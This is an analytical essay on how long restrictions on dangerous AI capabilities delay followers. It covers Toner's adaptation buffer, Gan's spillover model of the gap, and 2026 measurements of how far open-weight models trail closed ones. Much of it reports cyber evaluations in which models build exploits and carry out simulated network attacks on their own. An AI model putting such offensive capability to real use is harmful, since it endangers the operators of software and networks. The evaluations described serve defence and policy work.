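# How followers catch up and shrink the lead time that AI restrictions buy

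## What lead time is and why restrictions are meant to buy it

In AI policy, lead time is the time between one developer first reaching a capability and others reaching it. Companies and governments that restrict a dangerous capability often say they are buying lead time, so that everyone else can prepare while few people have the capability. The value of this depends on how long the lead time lasts and how much of it the restriction caused. People can easily credit the restriction with all of the lead time, including any that would have existed without it.

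On 7 April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Whoever finds such a flaw can repair or exploit it, so Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their own code first. The company wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction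 the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The leader is the developer or country that reaches a capability first, in this case Anthropic, and followers are those that reach it later. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "frontier AI" more loosely, for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Outsiders can usually observe only the public frontier, which counts only released models and in April 2026 was below what Anthropic had in-house. Reaching the frontier takes a great deal of compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run models, which in practice means chips, data centres and electricity.

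The followers that matter most are developers of open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. After releasing such a model, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw it, a loss that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). If a second company reaches a dangerous capability, only two companies have it as long as the model stays closed, but an open-weight release gives it to everyone with suitable hardware and effectively ends the lead time.

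### The kinds of restriction

Chip export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries so that developers there have less compute. The United States applies them to China.

A developer can also withhold a model, as Anthropic did, or stage its release, which means widening access group by group.

Access through a monitored service is a milder measure. Customers send requests to the developer's machines and never receive the model's weights, so the developer can filter requests and cut off people who break its rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable, a model about as capable as Mythos, with guardrails that soon blocked two testers writing for the security training company SANS when they tried it on cybersecurity work. By October Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualified.

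Secrecy about methods means that a developer guards its model's weights against theft and does not publish how it trained the model. Followers then have to work out for themselves what they could otherwise have read or stolen.

Governments can impose some of these measures on companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

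### Four ways to measure a lead

Claims about how far ahead a leader is, or how much time a restriction has bought, can refer to at least four quantities. Suppose a test scores capability in points, and a leader and a follower each gain two points a month. The leader scores 100 today, and the follower, which chip controls keep short of compute, scores 88.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
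|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | The time since the leader was at the follower's present capability; from the leader's side, its lead time | 6 months |
| Capability gap | The distance between the two on the capability scale at one date | 12 points |
| Catch-up time | How long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now | About 12 months |
| Bought delay | The date the follower reaches a capability under a restriction, minus the date it would have done so without the restriction | 2 months, if the follower would have reached 100 points in four months without the controls |

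The lag measures a follower's distance behind the leader in months and the gap measures it in points, but one can change while the other stays the same. If both developers sped up to four points a month, the gap would stay at 12 points while the lag shrank towards three months. The research group Epoch AI reports that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on its index.

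Catch-up time is harder to guess, because the follower slows down after the leader stops. At a constant two points a month, the follower would cover its 12 points in six months. But say that its own research, the progress it would make with no help from the leader, supplies only 0.4 points a month, and the other 1.6 are spillovers, progress it makes because the leader's knowledge or outputs reach it. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. If spillovers shrink in proportion to the gap, the follower is still almost four points short after six months and needs about 12 months to draw level. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the same figures, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Gan took them from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, not measurements.

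Bought delay is the measure that bears on whether a restriction was worth having, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on when the follower would have reached the same level without the restriction. A six-month lag therefore does not show that a restriction bought six months. In the example, the follower will reach 100 points six months from now. If it would also have taken that long without the chip controls, the controls bought no delay, and the lag may exist because the leader started earlier or hired better people. If the follower would have reached 100 points six months ago with unlimited chips, the controls bought a full year, twice what the lag suggests.

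How much time a restriction buys also depends on what it is compared with. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had crossed the Mythos threshold, and its weights were public within six months of Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic had published its own weights in April, everyone would have had the capability at once, so withholding the model bought the whole interval compared with open release. It bought less time compared with selling access through a monitored service, and how much less depends on how well the safeguards would have held and what Z.ai could have learned from the model's outputs.

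### The adaptation buffer

The best-known account of what lead time is for comes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts most of their premises, including that advanced AI may make it much easier to hack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, that enough people would try, and that society is not ready. She disputes their conclusion that only lasting nonproliferation can manage the risk.

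The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier example. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

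Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how quickly AI is advancing has a frontier target, and it can watch the few developers that run the largest clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox has a fixed-capability target, and each year more people can afford to reach that capability. She compares this to an imaginary world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

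Wide access is likely to come, so the practical question is how to prepare for it. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still get ready. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security and putting the best models into defensive software first. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches.

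Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Limited delays to open release would postpone wide access, while better forecasts and tests would let preparation begin earlier without holding any follower back. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

Toner says the plan may fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if the defences prove too hard to build. She also says that it does not cover the danger of people losing control of AI systems themselves, and that it is not an argument against chip export controls meant to limit how many players can build frontier models.

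The weak point, I think most readers would agree, is whether the buffer outlasts the work.

In the case of Mythos, Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks of lead time might have been enough for companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, because they control their own code and could patch it. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take far longer, so a lead that is ample for patching a web browser can be nearly useless for defending against a pathogen.

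### Resilience or nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt restrictions more than Toner does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define nonproliferation as policies that limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI capabilities. They contrast it with resilience, a concept they take from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, which means the capacity of a system to deal with harm.

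Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, and inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres as training gets cheaper. With limited exceptions, they expect nonproliferation to make society less resilient in the long run. If society relies on keeping models scarce, one leak of model weights can undo the policy overnight. Scarcity also means that many applications depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as the widespread use of Microsoft Windows helped worms spread in the 2000s.

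They returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the Mythos announcement. They estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, and conclude that resilience should be the urgent priority. They warn that a government determined to keep these capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. But they grant that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

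In *Beyond Glasswing*, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon (2026) see more value in that short period. AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them, and fixes cannot safely be rushed. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Early access lets defenders find vulnerabilities, then test and distribute patches, before attackers have the same tools. Ee and Kraprayoon also describe drawbacks: useful products arrive later, outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims, and organisations without access fall behind. They add that the extra time helps only if people use it. They compare it to the time bought by China's "zero Covid" policy, which held off the virus for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few vulnerable old people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than those used elsewhere.

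Leicht and Phillips-Robins give a different reason for some temporary restraint. A government can lift a ban on a closed model within weeks, as happened in June 2026, but it cannot recall open weights or exported chips. Even a short wait therefore preserves a choice that release or export would remove.

People disagree about how much harm the waiting prevents. Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos in April 2026 would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no collapse. At the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

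The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Toner wants limited delay and a great deal of preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor want preparation and will tolerate a little delay, while Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems. They disagree mainly about whether gaining a few months is worth the drawbacks of restrictions. Settling this requires knowing how many months a restriction gains, and whether and how fast that number shrinks as followers learn. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier on cyber skills by 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, so a defender who planned around the older figure could already be late.

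## How a lead shrinks: a model of the gap

Two followers can trail a leader by six months for different reasons. One does all its own research, while the other copies most of what it knows from the leader. The two leads look the same until, for example, the leader pauses or the follower loses access to chips, and then they change in very different ways. Gan built a small mathematical model of this in November 2026, in a paper on how long two rival countries could keep to an agreement to pause AI development.

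### The equation

The model uses the earlier example, with a test scored in points. The leader's speed, ν, is 2 points a month, and the follower's own research, a, adds 0.4 points a month. The follower also gains from spillovers, which Gan calls diffusion. The main assumption is again that spillovers are proportional to the capability gap. The spillover rate, δ, is the share of the gap that spillovers close each month. If the gap is G points, the follower gains δG points a month from spillovers and a + δG in total.

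The gap widens by whatever the leader gains and narrows by whatever the follower gains, so each month it changes by

ν − a − δG

In the example, the gap is 12 points and spillovers bring in 1.6 points a month, so δ is 1.6/12, or about 13% a month. The gap then changes by 2 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 0 points a month. The follower moves as fast as the leader and stays 12 points behind.

It would end up there from any other starting point too. Setting the change to zero and solving for G gives the resting gap:

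R = (ν − a)/δ

If the gap is wider than R, the follower has more to copy, so it outpaces the leader and the gap narrows. If the gap is smaller, spillovers dwindle and the follower drops back. Either way, the distance from the resting gap shrinks at the rate δ. A gap that started at G₀ is, after t months,

G(t) = R + (G₀ − R)e^(−δt)

There is a limit to how far a leader can lengthen the lag by going faster. If it sped up from 2 points a month to 3 and the follower's own research stayed the same, the gap would eventually widen from 12 points to 19.5, but the lag would grow from 6 months to only 6.5. The long-run lag is the resting gap divided by the leader's speed, or (1 − a/ν)/δ. However fast the leader moves, that stays below 1/δ, which is seven and a half months with these numbers.

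### Where the rule comes from

Economists have used the proportional rule for sixty years. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why education pays more when technology is changing. They had noticed that better educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier because they better understood the information from farm journals, seed companies and the Department of Agriculture.

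Nelson and Phelps tried two models. In the simpler one, the technology people use trails the best available knowledge by a fixed number of years, and education shortens the delay. They were not satisfied with this, partly because they thought the delay should depend on how profitable the untried techniques are. In the second, the technology in use improves in proportion to its distance from the best available, and education raises the proportion. Users then end up a constant percentage behind if knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate, but the gap shrinks towards zero if knowledge stops growing.

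The followers in this model never fully catch up, because they do no research of their own. Gan, who does not cite the 1966 paper, uses the same rule but adds the followers' own research. The version without that research still suits some cases. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies it to a country that cannot or will not build its own AI infrastructure and whose firms instead use foreign models over the internet.

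### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Suppose the leader halts. Its speed ν drops to zero, and the gap now shrinks by a + δG each month. In the example, the equation for G(t) becomes

G(t) = 15e^(−0.133t) − 3

The 3 is a/δ, and the 15 is the original 12 points plus that 3. The gap reaches zero when e^(−0.133t) has fallen to one fifth, which happens after about 12 months. The general formula for catch-up time is

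T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where ln is the natural logarithm and G is the gap at the moment the leader stops.

The follower needs twelve months, twice its six-month lag, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer to the leader. Near the end it advances at little more than 0.4 points a month, the speed of its own research.

Gan calls the original six months the raw lead, and shows that the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, where u = δG/a is the follower's spillovers divided by its own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that gets nothing from spillovers has a u of zero and a ratio of 1, so its catch-up time equals the raw lead. In the example, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. The ratio rises with u, so the more a follower depends on the leader, the longer a halted leader stays in front for a given raw lead.

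The six and twelve months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. The group put the United States' raw lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expected catching up to take longer than the raw lead because much of China's progress comes from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and from algorithms that Americans discovered. By the same reasoning, slowing American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

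Gan uses these estimates to solve the formula for u. If the lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, u must be about 3.9. That implies that δ is about 13% and that 80% of the follower's progress comes from spillovers, a share nobody has observed.

These formulas assume constant speeds, but in Gan's full model everything accelerates. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Compute also doubles every six months. When Gan fits this version to the same six and twelve months, δ is 10.6% a month and the spillover share is initially 81%. This δ is lower than the constant-speed figure of 13% because the follower's own research speeds up over time, so it can catch up in 12 months with less help.

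### When the leader slows down but does not stop

A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as its speed, ν, is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. Spillovers cannot carry the follower past the leader, because they fade to nothing as the gap closes. If ν is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the same point without the mathematics. Labs short of compute can improve algorithms and data faster than richer labs do, replicate those labs' inventions, or train on their models' outputs. Only faster progress of their own gives them a chance of overtaking, while the other two methods mainly help them catch up.

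In the example, a leader that slowed to 0.2 points a month, half the speed of the follower's own research, would lose its lead after about 16 months. If it slowed to 1 point a month, it would stay ahead for good, but the gap would shrink from 12 points towards 4.5 and the catch-up time from 12 months towards 7. So a leader can stay ahead and still lose much of the time it would have to react if something went wrong.

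In Gan's full model, the leader needs very little capability research to stay ahead. The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable. A leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research could then cut that share to 0.86% and stay ahead, though near that limit the catch-up time would eventually shrink to almost nothing. In one scenario, a leader that spends only 0.5% is overtaken after about 20 months.

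### The lead as a fixed gift

In the special case δ = 0, the model has no spillovers, and the gap changes by ν − a each month whatever its size. If a restriction delays a follower by three months, the follower never makes up that time, and everything it does from then on happens three months later than it would have. People often talk about bought time as if it were always fixed in this way.

If there are any spillovers, the extra distance created by a setback fades. If a one-off event, such as a cancelled chip shipment, sets the follower back six points, or three months of progress, the wider gap gives it more to copy, so it advances faster for a while. After t months, 6e^(−δt) points of the setback remain. At Gan's δ of 10.6% a month, the setback halves every six and a half months, and about 8% of it is left after two years. In the full model it fades slightly more slowly, because the setback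 also leaves the follower with weaker models for its research. This initially takes only about 0.3 percentage points off the monthly 10.6%, but the effect grows as models improve.

The resulting delay is even smaller. In the example, the follower would normally reach the leader's present level in six months. After the three-month setback, it reaches that level about five weeks late, and it reaches the level the leader will have a year from now only about a week late.

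The same arithmetic applies to one-off gains. If the follower stole the leader's best model and drew level overnight, the gap would reopen to more than six points within six months and keep widening towards 12, provided the stolen model did not also speed up the follower's own research. But if the stolen model could design a pathogen, the follower could still use it to do so after the gap reopened.

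A restriction that stays in force works differently from a one-off setback. It changes a or δ, and therefore the resting gap itself.

### Halving spillovers or halving own research

The table shows what happens in the example if δ or a falls to half its current value and stays there. The figures come from the constant-speed formulas, with ν at 2 points a month except where the leader halts. The last column gives the bought delay for the capability the leader already has.

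| Change | Catch-up time if the leader halts today | Long-run lag if the leader keeps moving | Delay in reaching the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| Halve spillovers (δ) | 16 months | 12 months | 2.6 months |
| Halve own research (a) | 16 months | 6.75 months | 0.4 months |
| Halve both | 24 months | 13.5 months | 3.5 months |

When the leader has halted, the cut to the follower's own research delays it as much as the cut to spillovers. The follower relies on spillovers in the early months, but most of its progress in the last stretch before it catches up comes from its own research.

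If the leader keeps moving, the follower never reaches that last stretch. Spillovers keep supplying most of the follower's progress, so halving δ doubles the long-run lag, while halving a adds less than a month. Chip controls and protection of algorithms can therefore look equally useful in an analysis of a pause but far from equally useful in an analysis of a race.

The numbers in the last column are small because the long-run lag builds up slowly. When δ halves, the follower's speed drops at once from 2 points a month to 1.2, then recovers as the gap widens and there is more to copy. After a year the lag is a little over nine months, still well short of its long-run value of twelve. A government that introduced such a restriction to delay a capability the leader already had would gain less than three months. It would gain more for capabilities further off, up to a limit of six months.

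In the full model, halving δ lengthens Gan's catch-up time to 14.9 months. This is a little less than the simple formula suggests, because the follower's own research keeps accelerating. Cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months.

### Compute growth during a pause

A lead can also shrink while the gap stays the same. If both countries agree to pause and comply, neither gains a point. But they keep installing chips, so whichever country later breaks the agreement can do so with more computing power.

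Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Compute doubles every six months, so the follower's own research capacity doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months.

The simple formula shows most of this. In the example, doubling *a* from 0.4 to 0.8 points a month cuts the catch-up time to 8.2 months, and doubling *a* again cuts it to 5.2. A follower without spillovers gains even more from waiting, because growing compute speeds up everything it does. In Gan's version of that case, catch-up time falls from 6 months at the start of the pause to 1.7 months after two years.

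After two years of pause, the leader would have half as much time to detect a breach and respond as it had at the start, but the usual measures of a lead would not show this. The capability gap is the same as on the first day. The calendar lag, taken literally, has grown from 6 months to 30, because the leader passed the follower's present level six months before the pause began.

### How far to trust the numbers

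The lead and catch-up time that Gan borrowed are judgments, which can change. In its earlier piece *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expected China to be 3 to 6 months behind.

The range of the lead matters. The next table varies the lead from 4 to 8 months and keeps the catch-up time at 12 months. The spillover shares are Gan's, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| Assumed lead | Implied δ per month | Spillover share | Half-life of a setback | Catch-up time with δ halved | Catch-up time with a halved |
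|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24% | 94% | 3 months | 19 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 13% | 80% | 5 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 7% | 58% | 9.5 months | 15 months | 18 months |

Halving δ and halving a therefore tie only in the middle row. If the leader halts, slowing spillovers delays catch-up more at a lead of 4 months, while slowing followers' own research delays it more at 8 months. Using the model to rank the two in this case would require better estimates of the lead and the catch-up time than anyone currently has.

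Better measurements of the lag would only partly solve this problem, because a steady six-month lag fits many combinations of a and δ. In the example, the follower's own research adds 0.4 points a month and δ is 13%. A follower with own research of 1.6 points a month and a δ of 3.3% would also stay six months behind, but it would catch a halted leader in less than seven months instead of twelve. To tell these followers apart, researchers would have to either observe a frontier leader stopping, which none has done for long enough, or track how quickly followers recover after an unusual jump or setback. Tracking recovery seems more practical, since its speed depends directly on δ.

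Gan's model may also make the follower too weak. The follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, a ratio of nearly 60 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one. With a ninth of the leader's compute and equal skill in using it, the follower's own research would run at a third of the leader's speed instead of 13%. In Gan's cases on either side of that speed, with the lag still six months, the follower catches up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. At a nine-to-one ratio, the leader would also have to keep about 5.6% of its compute on capability research to be sure of staying ahead, instead of the 0.86% above.

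National totals may not be the right comparison, though. *Why America Wins* points out that compute matters most when it is concentrated in a single project, and that both countries divide theirs among many companies. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips better than the United States did, the ratio between the leading projects could be well below nine to one, and the catch-up time even shorter.

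I think the assumption most likely to mislead is that δ is constant. Nelson and Phelps let the rate depend on the follower's education, because people have to understand a new technique before they can use it. AI developers need trained people too, but they also need chips to train on another model's outputs or test a published method. Chip controls would therefore lower δ as well as a. The bottom row of the halving table shows how much this could matter. A compute shortage that halved only the follower's own research would add less than a month to the long-run lag, but one that also halved δ would add seven and a half months.

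A monthly percentage also makes spillovers look smoother than they are, because one successful theft of model weights would close the whole gap at once. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China could get superhuman AI right after those companies build it.

In Gan's equation, the follower learns from the leader's true frontier, including models the leader has never released. That is plausible for stolen algorithms or researchers who change employers, but not for distillation, because a follower cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot access. If all spillovers came from released models, and the leader released each model two months after finishing it, the follower would settle six months behind the public frontier and eight months behind the true one. Each month of delay would add a month to the long-run lag,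 whereas in Gan's equation withholding a model has no effect unless it also lowers δ. The real effect is presumably somewhere between, depending on how much followers learn from outputs and how much from people, papers and theft.

In the model, a halt means that the leader's capability stops rising altogether, which is much stricter than most of what companies call a pause. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training an AI model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues. When a leader pauses this way, ν barely changes, and the 12 months of catch-up time do not apply.

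## How far behind followers are in 2026, and whether the gap is closing

Gan's model starts from a six-month lag, which is a forecaster's judgment. Researchers have also measured the lag directly, and their 2026 estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models two to ten months behind the best closed American ones. Much of this spread comes from differences in how they convert test scores into months and which models they compare.

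### From test scores to months

To measure a lag, researchers score a follower's model and look up when the leader first reached that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for major open-weight releases since May 2024. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier.

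This only works if a score means the same thing for old and new models. That rarely stays true of a single benchmark (a standard test) for long, because models soon solve nearly all of it. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. It came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests for school students, but was 34 points behind on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

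Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into an index, which gives each model one score. CAISI uses a version of item response theory, a method from exam research, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, on a scale where each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so DeepSeek's odds of success on the same task are about 14 times lower. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about once in 15 attempts.

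The gap an index shows depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them. CAISI weights five domains equally, and in the DeepSeek test the abstract reasoning domain had only one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. That benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics contests combined, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on it by 33 points. The two models would have looked closer if mathematics had carried more weight.

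### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months on its own index since January 2023, which it rounded to three in its headline. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a great deal. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, and returned that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

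The later average, four months, covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. This test is generous to followers, and the average would have been six months if Epoch had required a higher score outright.

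The eight-point capability gap fits the stricter figure better. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

CAISI's estimates of the lag are longer than Epoch's headline figures. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5 from August 2025. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

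Using an index from the company Artificial Analysis, Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate comes from trends fitted to data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Over 4.4 months, the tasks that closed models can handle become 1.74 times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

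### Cyber skills

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

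AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls halfway through a long attack lacks hacking skill or is just bad at following a long plan. This hardly matters to someone defending a network, since the attack fails either way, so the seven-month figure seems more relevant for autonomous attacks. The four-month figure is a better measure of how much a model could help a human hacker with a particular step. CAISI's cyber benchmarks also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the shorter lag.

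By AISI's measure, the lag is now shorter than in 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. But the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, in April. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

In preliminary tests in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the model trailed the best models on one benchmark, ExploitBench (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). ExploitBench gives models 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far they get in exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious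 outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which was enough for the institutes to conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. They did not convert these results into a lag in months. Kimi's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

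A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their claim. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

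Z.ai's announcement came just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that frontier dates to January or February, before Mythos. Both findings can be true, because a follower can match the feat that made a leader's model alarming and still do worse across a whole set of tests. A defender worried about that feat would have had closer to four months than seven.

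The table gives the main measurements in order of publication. The figures for GLM-5.2 come from subtracting release dates.

| Source | Published | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General capability | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January to May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
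| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |

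### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. The frontier rises in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leaders' models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore eight months behind the model that scored just below it and five months behind the one that scored just above it. CAISI and AISI name the older model that performs most similarly. Epoch and Raschka look for the date when the leaders reached or passed the follower's level, which can give a shorter lag from the same scores.

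The lag also grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score had not changed. Raschka's figures measure the lag on release days, when followers are closest, while Epoch's average also includes the days between releases.

Even the release date can be ambiguous. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag is two weeks longer if it is measured to the date the model could be downloaded rather than the date Z.ai announced it had built it.

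#### Public and private benchmarks

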